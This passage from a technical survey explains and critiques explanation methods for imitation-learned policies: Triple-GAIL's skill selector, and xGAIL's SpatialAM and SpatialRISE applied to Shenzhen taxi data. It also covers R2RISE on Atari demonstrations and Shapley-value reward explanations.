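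The experiments do not show how much of InfoGAIL's poor performance was due to imbalance. On Reacher, raising the ratio between the most common and rarest behaviours from 20 to 200 lowered InfoGAIL's NMI only from 0.328 to 0.291, while Ess-InfoGAIL's NMI fell from 0.704 to 0.625. None of these tests used equal amounts of each behaviour, which would have shown how InfoGAIL performs when its fixed probabilities are correct.

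### How Triple-GAIL trains a selector

InfoGAIL and Ess-InfoGAIL draw a code at random or let a person set it, but a driver decides whether to change lanes by looking at the traffic. *Triple-GAIL* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds a third network, the selector $C$, which chooses the skill based on the situation. All the demonstrations are labelled.

The discriminator now receives the label as well as the state and action. If the imitator steers right under the label "change left", the discriminator can detect the mismatch, which InfoGAIL's discriminator can't do. The objective is

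$$\min_{\pi,C}\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1-D)]+\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D]+(1-\omega)\,\mathbb{E}_{C}[\log D]+\lambda_ER_E+\lambda_GR_G-\lambda_HH(\pi),$$

where $D$ stands for $D(s,a,c)$ and $\omega$, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between two sources of imitated data. In the data from $\pi$, the label comes from a demonstration and the policy supplies the action. In the data from $C$, the state and action come from a run and the selector supplies the label.

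The terms $R_E$ and $R_G$ are necessary because errors in these two sources can cancel. Suppose that, with $\omega=0.5$, the combination of steering left and the label "left" makes up 30% of the expert's data, 40% of the policy's and 20% of the selector's. The average of 40% and 20% is 30%, so the best discriminator outputs 0.5, as it would if both networks were correct. $R_E$ prevents this by training the selector directly on the expert's labels:

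$$R_E=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log C(c|s,a)].$$

$R_G$ has the same form but uses the imitator's runs, which gives the selector extra training data. Fei and colleagues prove that with these terms the objective has a unique equilibrium, where the policy's data and the selector's data both match the expert's.

During training, each run starts from a labelled demonstration and keeps that label throughout. The policy's reward is $-\log D(s,a,c)$. After training, the selector chooses a label at every step from the current state and the previous action, so it doesn't infer the skill from the action the skill is supposed to explain. The previous action can still reveal the manoeuvre once the car has begun to turn.

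### Lane changes and a strategy game

The driving test used recordings of real traffic on Interstate 80 in California. Fei and colleagues took 150 demonstrations of 13 seconds each and labelled each one by rule as a left lane change, lane keeping or a right lane change, with 50 of each.

They left InfoGAIL out of the comparison because a person has to set its code, so the paper has no direct evidence of an advantage over it. The closest comparison is with a conditional GAIL whose policy also receives a label, but from a classifier trained separately and then fixed:

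| Method | Runs without a collision | Mean distance (m) | Correct skill chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 73.9% | 168.4 | – |
| Conditional GAIL | 65.5% | 149.8 | 83.2% |
| Triple-GAIL | 80.9% | 179.6 | 90.7% |
| Human drivers | 100% | 210 | – |

Labels alone did not improve the driving, since conditional GAIL crashed more often than plain GAIL. Training the selector together with the policy seems to matter more. Removing $R_G$ lowered the selector's accuracy to 81.3%, slightly below the fixed classifier's, and removing $R_E$ lowered it to 69.6%.

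The other test was Mini-RTS, a simple strategy game with two built-in opponents. One defends until it has five tanks and then attacks, and the other sends long-range tanks on hit-and-run raids. The experts were two scripted strategies, each designed for one opponent. They won 95.2% and 90.6% of games against their intended opponents, but only 38.2% and 54.3% with the opponents swapped.

Triple-GAIL won 73.9% of its games against the defender and 68.3% against the raider. When the researchers gave it the true labels instead of the selector's choices, it won 78.9% and 76.3%. Wrong choices of strategy therefore lowered its win rates by 5 and 8 percentage points. The label can't explain the remaining gaps to the expert, about 16 and 14 points, which come from playing the right strategy less well.

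### What the labels stand for

The two tests differ in how much a label explains. The driving labels describe what the car did, so "it moved left because it was changing lanes to the left" only restates the action. The selector's choice of label is informative if it comes before the car moves, but it doesn't show which feature of the traffic prompted that choice. In Mini-RTS, the label identifies the opponent's strategy, so "it built several long-range tanks because the opponent was raiding" gives a reason for the action. That reason also holds for the expert, because the researchers matched each script to an opponent.

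Labels give the codes names that stay the same across training runs and that other people can check, but the discrete codes can then represent only distinctions that someone has already drawn. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the number of behaviours in advance and labelled examples of each. For example, labelling Reacher demonstrations only by target doesn't distinguish the two ways of bending the elbow to reach it. Ess-InfoGAIL's continuous code $\epsilon$ could in principle represent this difference, but no labels fix its meaning.

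Some recent work takes these distinctions from other models. *Learning Semantic Atomic Skills for Multi-Task Robotic Manipulation* (2025) criticises earlier methods of learning discrete robot skills for ambiguous boundaries, and uses vision-language models, which relate images to text, to decide where one skill ends and the next begins. The resulting skills are easier to name, but they follow how these models describe a task, and the demonstrator may have divided it differently.

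## xGAIL's global explanation: the traffic pattern that most favours an action

A label such as "change left" doesn't show which feature of the traffic led to the lane change. Pan and colleagues address this with xGAIL, which explains the choices of a trained, plain GAIL network without using latent codes or labels. Its global explanation, SpatialAM, is the traffic pattern that makes the network most likely to choose a given direction. Its local explanation, SpatialRISE, scores how much each part of a pattern matters.

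### The taxi data

The recordings come from 17,877 taxis in Shenzhen, China, between July and September 2016. About every 30 seconds, each taxi reported its position and whether it had a passenger. Pan and colleagues divide the city into square cells 0.01 degrees (roughly a kilometre) on a side and keep the 1,934 that taxis can reach. They divide the day into 288 five-minute slots. A state is a cell, a slot and a day of the week. In each state, the driver has nine possible actions: moving to one of the eight neighbouring cells or staying put.

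The network receives each state as a map of the 15 × 15 cells around the taxi. The map has five layers, called channels. Four describe traffic: the number of pickups, traffic volume, traffic speed and waiting time. The fifth contains distances to 23 landmarks, including train stations, shopping malls, hospitals and the airport. The input therefore has $5\times15\times15=1125$ numbers.

Zhang and colleagues, who worked with the same recordings, computed each of the four traffic features from the taxis' GPS records as a historical average for one cell, time slot and day of the week. "Traffic volume" is the average number of taxis, not of all vehicles.

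If xGAIL uses the same definitions, its map shows the usual traffic for that time and weekday rather than the traffic the driver saw. The network would receive the same map every Friday at 6:50 p.m., whether or not a football match was about to end. Each location could have at most $288\times7=2016$ different maps.

### The policy network and its missing test

The policy network is convolutional, a design developed for images. Its first layer passes filters over the map, and each filter computes a weighted sum over a 3 × 3 block of cells in all five channels. Two more convolutional layers combine the results into larger patterns. Three ordinary layers, with 120, 84 and 10 units, turn these patterns into action probabilities. The paper doesn't explain why there are ten outputs for nine actions.

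Pan and colleagues write that the trained network predicts an action just as the driver does, but they report no test on driving outside its training data. Pan's dissertation, *Making Sense of Human-generated Spatial-temporal Data from Urban Environment* (2021), repeats the study with the same figures and also reports no such test. Neither work specifies whether the network learned from one driver or many.

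The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who removed 20 frequently visited cells from the training data for each of 3,044 high-earning drivers, then compared the model's action probabilities in those cells with how often the driver had taken each action. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence was 0.69 for GAIL, 0.66 for behaviour cloning and 0.50 for their own method, cGAIL. For scale, a model that was certain of an action the driver took half the time would have a divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

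These figures are only a rough guide to xGAIL. The GAIL network in this test had a different design and received a map of only 5 × 5 cells, and predicting behaviour in unfamiliar cells is harder than in familiar ones. The reported Euclidean distance between GAIL's predictions and the drivers' probabilities is also only 0.018, which would normally mean that the two were almost identical, so it is hard to say how good the predictions were.

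If the network imitates the expert drivers badly, a faithful explanation of the network can describe a preference that the drivers don't have.

### Activation maximisation

SpatialAM adapts a technique called activation maximisation. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to suit the inputs, whereas activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. For the taxi network it works as follows:

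1. Choose a target action $a$, such as going northeast, and a starting map $O$.
2. Compute the gradient of $\pi(a|O)$, which gives the rate at which the probability changes as each number in the map rises.
3. Move every number a small step in the direction that raises the probability, $O\leftarrow O+\eta\,\partial\pi(a|O)/\partial O$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
4. Repeat until the probability stops rising.

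The result is a local maximum, so no small change to the map would improve it, although a very different map might do better.

A simpler method is to look through the recordings for the real state in which the network gives the action the highest probability. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) defends building a state by search instead, on the grounds that this separates what causes the network's behaviour from what merely accompanies the cause. Suppose that, among the recorded maps, going northeast is most probable on one with many pickups near a market and slow traffic by a river. That map alone doesn't show whether the slow traffic matters. A search that starts from a neutral map will change the traffic by the river only if doing so raises the probability of going northeast.

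A feature can cause the network's output even if it only accompanies the expert's reason for acting. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes an experiment that started from a picture of a fish and adjusted it to raise an image classifier's output for "reel", the fishing equipment. The adjustments added more fish but no reels. Presumably the training photographs of reels often included fish, so the classifier had learned to treat fish as evidence of a reel. The resulting picture correctly showed what the classifier responded to, but would mislead anyone who wanted to know what a reel looks like.

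Maximising a probability causes a further ambiguity. A network usually computes a score for each action and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes them add up to one. If all nine scores are equal, each action has a probability of 0.11. Raising the score for northeast by 2.08 increases its probability to 0.5, but so does lowering each of the other eight scores by 2.08. For this reason, *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) recommends maximising the score before the softmax. SpatialAM maximises the probability, so its map for northeast may show a traffic pattern that raises the score for northeast or one that lowers the scores for the other actions.

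### Why the preferred input looks unreal

When Pan and colleagues ran the search without any constraint, it produced a map that did not resemble real traffic. On this map, the network assigned a probability of 0.98 to going northeast, compared with 0.30 in the real state shown beside it.

The gradient only gives the change in each cell that would raise the action's probability. The calculation doesn't account for what real traffic is like, so the search can put a jam in one cell and empty roads in the next, or even produce a negative number of pickups. Training fits the network's behaviour to recorded maps, but the search soon produces maps unlike them.

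Unrealistic inputs are also a problem with other kinds of data. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes generated images that classifiers labelled with high confidence but people couldn't recognise. Blurring the images and shrinking their pixel values at each step of generation made some of them clearer, but many then never reached 99% confidence. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021) warns of the same problem with recordings of brain activity. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), blurring and small random shifts removed only some of the artificial patterns in inputs generated for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

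Constraints of this kind are called regularisation. A common one is the L2 penalty, which keeps the input values small by subtracting $\lambda\lVert O\rVert_2$ from the quantity being maximised, where $\lVert O\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs.

*"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) argues that regularisation is itself an interpretation, which the researcher makes before seeing the result. A search that penalises unnatural-looking images will tend to return one that looks natural. Because the penalty is partly responsible for this realistic appearance, it is weak evidence that the network has learned a realistic concept.

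### SpatialAM

Pan and colleagues object to the L2 penalty because it ignores geography. Traffic in neighbouring cells tends to be similar, a property called spatial autocorrelation, since a jam usually spreads over more than one cell. Their alternative penalises distance from an average map $\bar O$:

$$O^*=\arg\max_O\;\Big\{\pi(a|O)-\lambda\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(O_i-\bar O_i\big)^2\Big\}.$$

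Here $i$ runs over the $n$ numbers in the map. They call the negative of the mean squared distance the "realness" of the map. $\bar O$ is the average of all observations recorded at the taxi's location, whichever action the driver took next. The search starts with the location and landmark distances filled in and all traffic values set to zero.

For going northeast, the results were:

| Map | Probability of northeast |
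|---|---|
| Real state | 0.30 |
| Search without a penalty | 0.98 |
| Search with an L2 penalty ($\lambda=0.05$) | 0.42 |
| SpatialAM ($\lambda=98$) | 0.41 |

The L2 penalty and SpatialAM reach almost the same probability, so the case for SpatialAM depends on whether its map is more realistic. Pan and colleagues judge that it is, based on pictures of the traffic-volume channel.

They also tried values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 100. As $\lambda$ rose, the map moved closer to the average and the probability fell. They recommend a $\lambda$ of at least 98, where the mean squared distance was at most 0.005 and the probability had levelled off at 0.41. With $\lambda=98$, the penalty for a distance of 0.005 is $98\times0.005=0.49$, so a map that far from the average is worth choosing only if it raises the probability by about 0.49.

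As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the best map approaches the average map, and the probability of the action on it approaches $\pi(a|\bar O)$. If the curve has really levelled off, the network may therefore give northeast a probability of about 0.41 on the average map itself, before any search. Pan and colleagues don't report that probability, so we can't tell how much the search adds.

### Whether closeness to an average captures spatial structure

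The penalty treats each cell separately. Take a row of four cells whose average values are all 10, and compare two candidate maps:

| Map | Values | Mean squared distance from average | Sum of differences between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 12, 12, 8, 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Alternating | 12, 8, 12, 8 | 4 | 12 |

SpatialAM penalises the two maps equally, although only the first has the kind of spatial pattern that Pan and colleagues want to preserve. The last column shows the total variation, a penalty that does compare neighbouring cells. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes its use for images and also covers searches that use a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images. According to the survey, these searches give the most natural colours and overall structure. A generator trained on recorded traffic maps could be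 used in the same way here.

A map close to the average inherits some spatial structure, because the average has busy and quiet districts. But the average need not resemble any real situation. Suppose a location has only two recorded maps. In the morning there are 100 taxis near the station and none near the market, and in the evening the numbers are reversed. The average has 50 taxis in each place, which never happens. SpatialAM gives this average map a penalty of zero, while each real map is at a mean squared distance of 2,500 from it.

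Averaging over the day also makes it unclear what time the result represents. Pan and colleagues assign one of their northeast maps to 6:50–6:55 p.m., but do not explain how the search accounts for time of day when it averages over all observations at the location.

Pan and colleagues' comparison with the older penalties, which used the same range of $\lambda$ for every method, gives another reason to doubt the realness score. With an L2 penalty and $\lambda=98$, any map with $\lVert O\rVert_2$ above $1/98$, or about 0.01, scores worse on the penalised objective than a map with no traffic, because no probability can exceed 1. The best map is therefore almost blank. Yet they report that all three methods (L1, L2 and SpatialAM) reached a similarly high realness at this $\lambda$. An almost blank map apparently counts as about as realistic as SpatialAM's map, perhaps because most cells have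 low values on average.

This also weakens the claim that SpatialAM finds maps with higher probabilities than the other methods at equal realness. At $\lambda=98$, the L2 search can barely change the map, while SpatialAM can still adjust it around the average. With $\lambda$ at only 0.05, the L2 map in the earlier table had a slightly higher probability than SpatialAM's.

### What the search changed

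A reader who finds a busy district on SpatialAM's map can't conclude that the network responds to it, since the district may be busy on the average map too. We can separate the two by using the fact that the gradient of the objective is zero at its maximum. For each number in the map, this gives

$$O^*_i-\bar O_i=\frac{n}{2\lambda}\,\frac{\partial\pi(a|O^*)}{\partial O_i}.$$

The right-hand side is zero for any cell where a small change doesn't affect the probability, so that cell keeps its average value. A cell ends up above average if more traffic there would make northeast more likely, and below average if it would make northeast less likely. The four traffic channels contain 900 numbers in total, so the factor $n/2\lambda$ is about 4.6 when $\lambda=98$.

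The map's difference from the average therefore explains the network's preference. Suppose the average number of pickups is 80 near the market and 5 in a side street, and SpatialAM's map has 80 and 9. The market has the higher count on the map, but only the side street affects the probability of going northeast. Pan and colleagues display the maps rather than their differences from the average, and use SpatialRISE to find the areas that matter.

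The search also returns only one map, but a network may favour the same direction for unrelated reasons. It might favour northeast in the evening because of pickups at a market and in the morning because of long waits at a station to the south. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* addresses this problem in image classifiers, where one neuron can respond to several types of feature. Starting the search from different real maps could reveal more than one pattern, but SpatialAM starts with all the traffic at zero.

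### More favourable than any recorded state

Pan and colleagues also compared each SpatialAM map with the real state in which the network gave the target action its highest probability. The probability was higher on the map by 0.29 on average, with differences ranging from 0.11 to 0.39. For northeast, the map's 0.41 exceeds the real state's 0.30 by 0.11, which matches the smallest difference, so that real state may have been the most favourable one in the data.

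They present these gaps as a success, because the search is meant to find high probabilities. But the gaps are also evidence against the claim that the maps are realistic. If a recorded map were almost the same as SpatialAM's, one would expect the network to give it almost the same probability. Yet for every action, even the recorded state with the highest probability was at least 0.11 lower. Either no recorded map is very similar to SpatialAM's, or the network's output changes sharply between similar maps.

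In both cases there is no evidence that any driver faced the situation on the map. The network's probability for that map is an extrapolation, which the recordings don't determine. Suppose the number of pickups to the northeast ranges from 0 to 60 in the data, and drivers go northeast more often as it rises, up to 30% of the time. One network might continue the trend, reaching 90% at 150 pickups. Another might level off at 60 and then decline. Both imitate the drivers equally well on the recorded maps, but an unpenalised search would return about 150 pickups for the first and about 60 for the second.

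SpatialAM's penalty limits this effect by keeping the map near the average, but doesn't remove it. One could measure the remaining effect by training several networks on the same recordings with different random starting weights and comparing the maps SpatialAM produces for each. A feature that appeared in all the maps would be more likely to come from the drivers' behaviour. Pan and colleagues explain a single trained network, so they don't make this comparison.

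### A tendency and not a decision

SpatialAM is global in that it searches over all possible traffic maps, but each search covers one location and one action. Explaining the whole network would take $1934\times9=17{,}406$ maps. Pan and colleagues show results for two locations, with northeast as the target action for one and southwest for the other.

A driver's preference at one location may not hold at another. Zhang and colleagues, using an older method that infers a reward function, found that one driver seemed to prefer fast traffic in the east of Shenzhen and slow traffic in the west. Preferences differed significantly between locations for most of the drivers they examined.

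Explaining a single decision requires the map from the driver's actual state. In the real state where northeast had a probability of 0.30, the pickups that raise the probability on SpatialAM's map may have been absent, and the 0.30 may have come from something else. SpatialAM's map doesn't show which features of the real map mattered or which earlier decisions brought the taxi to that state. Even on SpatialAM's map, the network would choose an action other than northeast 59% of the time.

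## xGAIL's local explanation: which parts of the map an action depends on

To explain a single choice, SpatialRISE, the local half of xGAIL, scores every cell of the map by how much the network's output depended on it. Pan and colleagues adapted the method from one for image classifiers that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced in *RISE*.

### Covering parts of the input at random

RISE covers random parts of an image and records how the classifier's output changes. In one example, a classifier assigned some probability to "cow" when shown a photograph of several sheep. The RISE map showed that the evidence for a cow came from the one black sheep, perhaps because the classifier's training photographs included few black sheep.

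Applied to the taxi network, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random mask $M$ with one number for each cell, 1 to keep the cell and 0 to cover it.
2. Multiply the map by the mask and record the probability of the chosen action, $\pi(a|O\odot M)$.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Average the masks, weighting each by the probability recorded with it, and divide by the average mask value.

With $N$ masks, the score of cell $i$ is

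$$S(i)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(i)]}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\pi(a|O\odot M_k)\,M_k(i).$$

A cell scores highly if the action tends to be probable when the cell is visible. The calculation uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any policy, whereas SpatialAM also needs gradients.

Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask by drawing a 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarging it to the size of the image so that its edges are smooth, and shifting it by a random amount. They don't mask pixels independently because an image of 224 × 224 pixels has $2^{50176}$ possible masks, and small scattered changes can make a classifier's output vary erratically. They used 4,000 masks for one classifier and 8,000 for another, and some of the resulting maps were still noisy.

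### What a score means

Suppose the input has only two features, the pickups to the northeast and the traffic in a side street. The network goes northeast with probability 0.9 if the pickups are visible and 0.1 if they are not, and it ignores the side street. If RISE keeps each feature half the time, four masks are equally likely:

| Pickups | Side street | Probability of northeast |
|---|---|---|
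| Kept | Kept | 0.9 |
| Kept | Covered | 0.9 |
| Covered | Kept | 0.1 |
| Covered | Covered | 0.1 |

The score for pickups is 0.9, the average of the two rows that keep them. The score for the side street is 0.5, the average of the first and third rows. This score is not 0 even though the network ignores the side street completely. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains that, with masks of zeros and ones, a RISE score is the model's average output when the feature is included. An ignored feature therefore gets the model's average output over all masks.

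This average depends on how often the masks cover cells. Pan and colleagues cover cells with probability 0.3 in their comparison, which would raise the side street's score to $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$ without any change to the network. Subtracting the average from every score corrects for this. If a cell is equally likely to be covered or visible, the pickups then score 0.4 and the side street 0.

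A feature that makes the action less likely scores below the average. If the network's probability of going northeast is 0.1 when a traffic jam is visible and 0.9 when it isn't, the jam scores 0.1. The output depends on the jam as strongly as it did on the pickups, but on a map coloured from low to high scores, the jam would look less important than the side street that has no effect on the output.

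Covering features in random combinations can reveal important features that covering them one at a time would miss. Suppose the probability of northeast is 0.9 if pickups are visible at either of two markets, and 0.1 if both are covered. Covering one market then changes nothing, so a test of single features would find both irrelevant. If random masks cover each market independently half the time, the probability averages 0.9 when a given market is visible, compared with 0.7 across all masks.

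### SpatialRISE: masks that follow the map

Pan and colleagues object that RISE's smooth random masks don't account for geography. The areas RISE marks as important are large and don't line up with city districts, and similar cells in one district can get very different scores. SpatialRISE instead divides the map into regions and masks whole regions at a time.

The division uses the Getis-Ord statistic, which measures whether high or low values cluster around a cell:

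$$G_i^*=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}x_j-\bar X\sum_j w_{ij}}{S\sqrt{\dfrac{n\sum_j w_{ij}^2-\big(\sum_j w_{ij}\big)^2}{n-1}}}.$$

Here $x_j$ is the value in cell $j$, $\bar X$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation over all $n$ cells, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if cells $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The numerator is the total around cell $i$ minus the total for an average neighbourhood. On a 15 × 15 map with a mean of 10 pickups per cell and a standard deviation of 10, if a cell and its eight neighbours average 30 pickups, the score is $(270-90)/29.5$, or about 6.1, which indicates a hotspot. A strongly negative score indicates a coldspot.

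If a cell's score is further from zero than a chosen threshold, it joins a neighbouring region whose scores have the same sign, or starts a new one. Every other cell forms a region of its own. Each region is a patch of similar values in one channel, not necessarily a district with a common function. On a map with 100 pickups in one cell and 10 in all the others, the busy cell and its eight neighbours would all score about 4.9 if each cell counts as its own neighbour, as is usual with this statistic. A threshold below that would group all nine into one hotspot.

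To make a mask, SpatialRISE decides at random whether to keep or cover each region, then varies the cells within it:

$$m(i)=\begin{cases}1-\alpha u_i & \text{if the region is kept}\\ \alpha u_i & \text{if the region is covered.}\end{cases}$$

The number $u_i$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each cell, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of variation. With $\alpha=0.2$, cells in a kept region retain 80–100% of their values, and cells in a covered region retain 0–20%. The last step is RISE's weighted average of the masks.

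The published maps colour these scores from 0 to 1, and Pan and colleagues interpret a value near 1 as a cell the driver considers heavily. They presumably rescaled the scores, because an unscaled score near 1 would mean that the network almost always went northeast when the cell was visible, and it gives northeast a probability of only 0.41 on SpatialAM's complete map. If they did, the darkest cell on a map has the highest score there, but its colour doesn't show how much the probability depends on it. Scores between 0.40 and 0.41 could produce the same picture as scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

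### A covered cell has zero traffic

Multiplying a cell by zero sets it to no pickups, no taxis, a speed of zero or no waiting time, depending on the channel, rather than marking the information as missing. Zero pickups make a place less attractive to a driver looking for passengers, but a waiting time of zero may make it more attractive. Covering only one channel can produce a street with no taxis but an average taxi speed of 40 km/h.

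Petsiuk and colleagues warn of a similar effect in images. If a plain background covers all of a photograph except an oval patch, the classifier may label the patch a balloon, because the covering removes some evidence but also adds an oval outline.

Cells whose value is already zero present the opposite problem, because multiplying them by a mask changes nothing. If a driver goes northeast because there are never any passengers to the southwest, the empty cells there can't get a high score of their own, even if the imitator has learned to depend on them as the driver does. A method that replaced masked cells with typical values could detect this dependence.

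The choice of replacement matters for busy cells too. Suppose a market has 80 pickups on the map being explained and also 80 on average. Replacing its value with zero could change the network's output sharply, while replacing it with the average would change nothing. Using zero measures what the market contributes compared with having no passengers there, and using the average measures the effect of anything unusual about the market at this moment. A driver who always finds passengers at the market might give it as a reason for going northeast, but it wouldn't explain why the driver went that way today and not yesterday.

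SpatialRISE scores only the four traffic channels, so the importance maps don't show how much the network's choice depends on distances to landmarks.

### Tests of the importance maps

Petsiuk and colleagues argue against judging an importance map by whether it looks right to people. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, and a map that correctly highlighted the road would then look wrong. They propose two tests that use only the network. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the network's predicted probability falls, so lower scores are better. The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred image in the same order, and higher scores are better. On one classifier, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, scored 0.122 and 0.694.

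Pan and colleagues compared SpatialRISE with three alternatives by eye, using maps of the pickup channel:

| Method | How it makes masks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | Smooth random patches | Missed two busy districts, Longhua Market and the Dalang business centre |
| PixelRISE | Each cell independently | Scattered noise |
| SolidRISE | Whole regions, same value for every cell | Outlined both districts, with one score for each region |
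| SpatialRISE | Whole regions, with variation inside | Outlined both districts, with different scores inside each |

The outlines are weak evidence about the network because SolidRISE and SpatialRISE draw the regions from the pickup counts before running it. Only the scores depend on the network, so the market's outline would be available as a region even if the network ignored the market.

The differences within a region are also uncertain. Pan and colleagues attribute PixelRISE's noise to the network being insensitive to changes in single cells. But SpatialRISE also relies on single cells for its finer detail, and it varies them less. PixelRISE switches a cell fully on or off, while SpatialRISE with $\alpha=0.2$ changes a cell independently of its neighbours by at most a fifth of its value. Suppose the action's probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 across masks, and fully covering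 one cell would lower it by 0.01. After 4,000 masks, the random error in the difference between that cell's score and an irrelevant neighbour's would be at least four times the true difference. Pan and colleagues don't report how many masks they used.

xGAIL also includes a quantitative test, which covered one region in each of the four traffic channels and varied how many of the four had the highest SpatialRISE score in their channel. For each count, the test recorded the largest fall in the action's probability. The fall was greatest when all four covered regions were top-scored.

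This test measures faithfulness to the network. It supports the claim that the network's output depends on the regions SpatialRISE selects, at least on the maps tested. However, some regions contain many cells and others only one, so a region could cause a large fall because it covers more of the map. The test also didn't include regions chosen by ordinary RISE, so it gives no evidence that SpatialRISE is more faithful than RISE. Because the test doesn't use the driver's own behaviour, a network that had learned the wrong reasons for the driver's choices could pass just as well.

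### Three findings about taxi drivers

Pan and colleagues combined the two halves of xGAIL to reach three conclusions about how drivers search for passengers. Their main example is a location where the target action is going northeast:

| Channel | Where the important cells were | Values on the map | Conclusion about drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickups | Northeast, near Longhua Market | High | They favour areas with many pickups |
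| Traffic volume and waiting time | Southeast, near Shenzhen North Railway Station | High | They avoid heavy traffic and long waits |
| Traffic speed | Southwest | High | They avoid areas with fast traffic |

SpatialAM's map alone can't show whether the network responds to the busy station, but the importance scores are evidence that it does. A high score means the network is more likely to select northeast when the station's traffic is visible than when SpatialRISE replaces it with zero. This is consistent with the network steering away from heavy traffic.

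The reason for turning away is less clear. Pan and colleagues suggest that high volume and long waits indicate traffic jams. But if traffic volume counts only taxis, a high volume near a railway station could be taxis queuing for passengers, and a driver might turn away to avoid the competition. The importance map would look the same in either case.

The finding about speed surprised Pan and colleagues, since one would expect a driver to prefer free-flowing roads. They conjecture that fast traffic indicates motorways, where nobody waits for a taxi. Their map of the city's 455,944 road segments could have shown whether the important cells contained motorways, but they don't report checking. Also, if a lack of pickups were the whole reason, speed would add nothing to the pickup counts the network already receives for those cells.

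All three findings come from maps for only two location-action pairs. Pan and colleagues describe similar patterns at both locations for pickups and for traffic volume and waiting time, but they support the finding about speed with only the northeast example. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers' preferences can differ between locations, so the speed finding may not hold elsewhere.

The larger problem is that Pan and colleagues computed these importance scores on maps generated by SpatialAM, not on states a driver had faced. The scores show which parts of an artificial pattern keep the action's probability high. The three findings are therefore hypotheses about drivers, drawn from the network's response to situations that may never have occurred. SpatialRISE can be applied to any map, and applying it to the recorded map on which the network gave northeast a probability of 0.30 would explain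 the network's output in a situation where a driver actually made a choice.

### R2RISE: covering the training data

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) object in *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* that xGAIL reduces imitation to image classification, because it analyses a few inputs and leaves out most of the demonstrations. They also call xGAIL specific to one model. This second criticism is less convincing, since SpatialRISE can be applied to any policy that takes a map as input, however the policy was trained.

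Their own method, R2RISE, applies random masks to the demonstrations. It arranges them as one large picture, with a row for each demonstration and a column for each stretch of time. It then removes random parts, trains a new imitator on the rest, and lets this imitator play the game. The score of a part is

$$S(i)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(i)]}\sum_{k=1}^{N}R(\pi_k)\,M_k(i),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the imitator trained with mask $k$ and $R(\pi_k)$ is its average return, or total reward in the game. This is RISE's formula with the return in place of the action's probability.

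R2RISE avoids one weakness of SpatialRISE by retraining. The taxi network was never trained on maps with a blank district, so its response to one may reflect only the map's unfamiliarity. In R2RISE, each imitator learns from fewer examples and then plays the ordinary game. This requires a lot of computation. Zheng and colleagues planned 100 masks for each of five random seeds and five levels of removal, or 2,500 trained imitators for one imitation method on one game.

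The experiments tested behaviour cloning and GAIL on two Atari games, Breakout and BeamRider. Expert policies trained by reinforcement learning supplied 20 demonstrations of 1,000 frames each. Each group of ten consecutive frames shared one score. The highest-scoring frames showed enemy ships being shot in BeamRider and the ball rebounding from the blocks, walls and paddle in Breakout.

To check the scores, Zheng and colleagues trained some imitators on only the most important frames and others on the same number of the least important ones. In BeamRider, the important frames always gave better results. In Breakout, they gave better results until the imitators received more than about 60% of the data, after which the results fluctuated. In a preliminary experiment, ten imitators trained with different masks had very different returns, which Zheng and colleagues took as evidence that frames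 differ in importance. But part of the variation may have come from the imitators' initial weights if each imitator started with new random ones, as the algorithm specifies.

R2RISE explains how the demonstration frames contributed to an imitator's success at the game. It can't explain a single action, because a frame's score is the same in every situation the trained imitator faces. The scores also reflect the imitator's return rather than how closely it copies the expert. If the expert had a habit that lost it points, the frames showing that habit could get low scores even though an imitator would need them to reproduce the expert's behaviour.

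### Shapley values for a learned reward

Shapley values also score features, and they give an ignored feature exactly zero. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. In the example with the pickups and the side street, adding the pickups raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 in either order, and adding the side street never changes it. Their values are therefore 0.8 and 0, which sum to the difference between the output with all features present and the output with all features absent. As with RISE, someone has to choose what the network receives in place of an absent feature.

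The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes networks trained to predict a policy's Shapley values. It proves that a sufficiently flexible, perfectly trained network predicts them exactly for every state the policy visits. The proof doesn't cover other states, which may include maps generated by SpatialAM.

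In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) studied taxi drivers' routes in Shanghai and used Shapley values to explain the reward that a network had learned, not the policy. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) for this analysis instead of GAIL because GAIL has no specific structure for estimating a reward function.

AIRL builds the reward into the discriminator. With $D$ again the probability that a pair came from the imitator, it sets

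$$D=\frac{\pi(a|s)}{e^{R}+\pi(a|s)},$$

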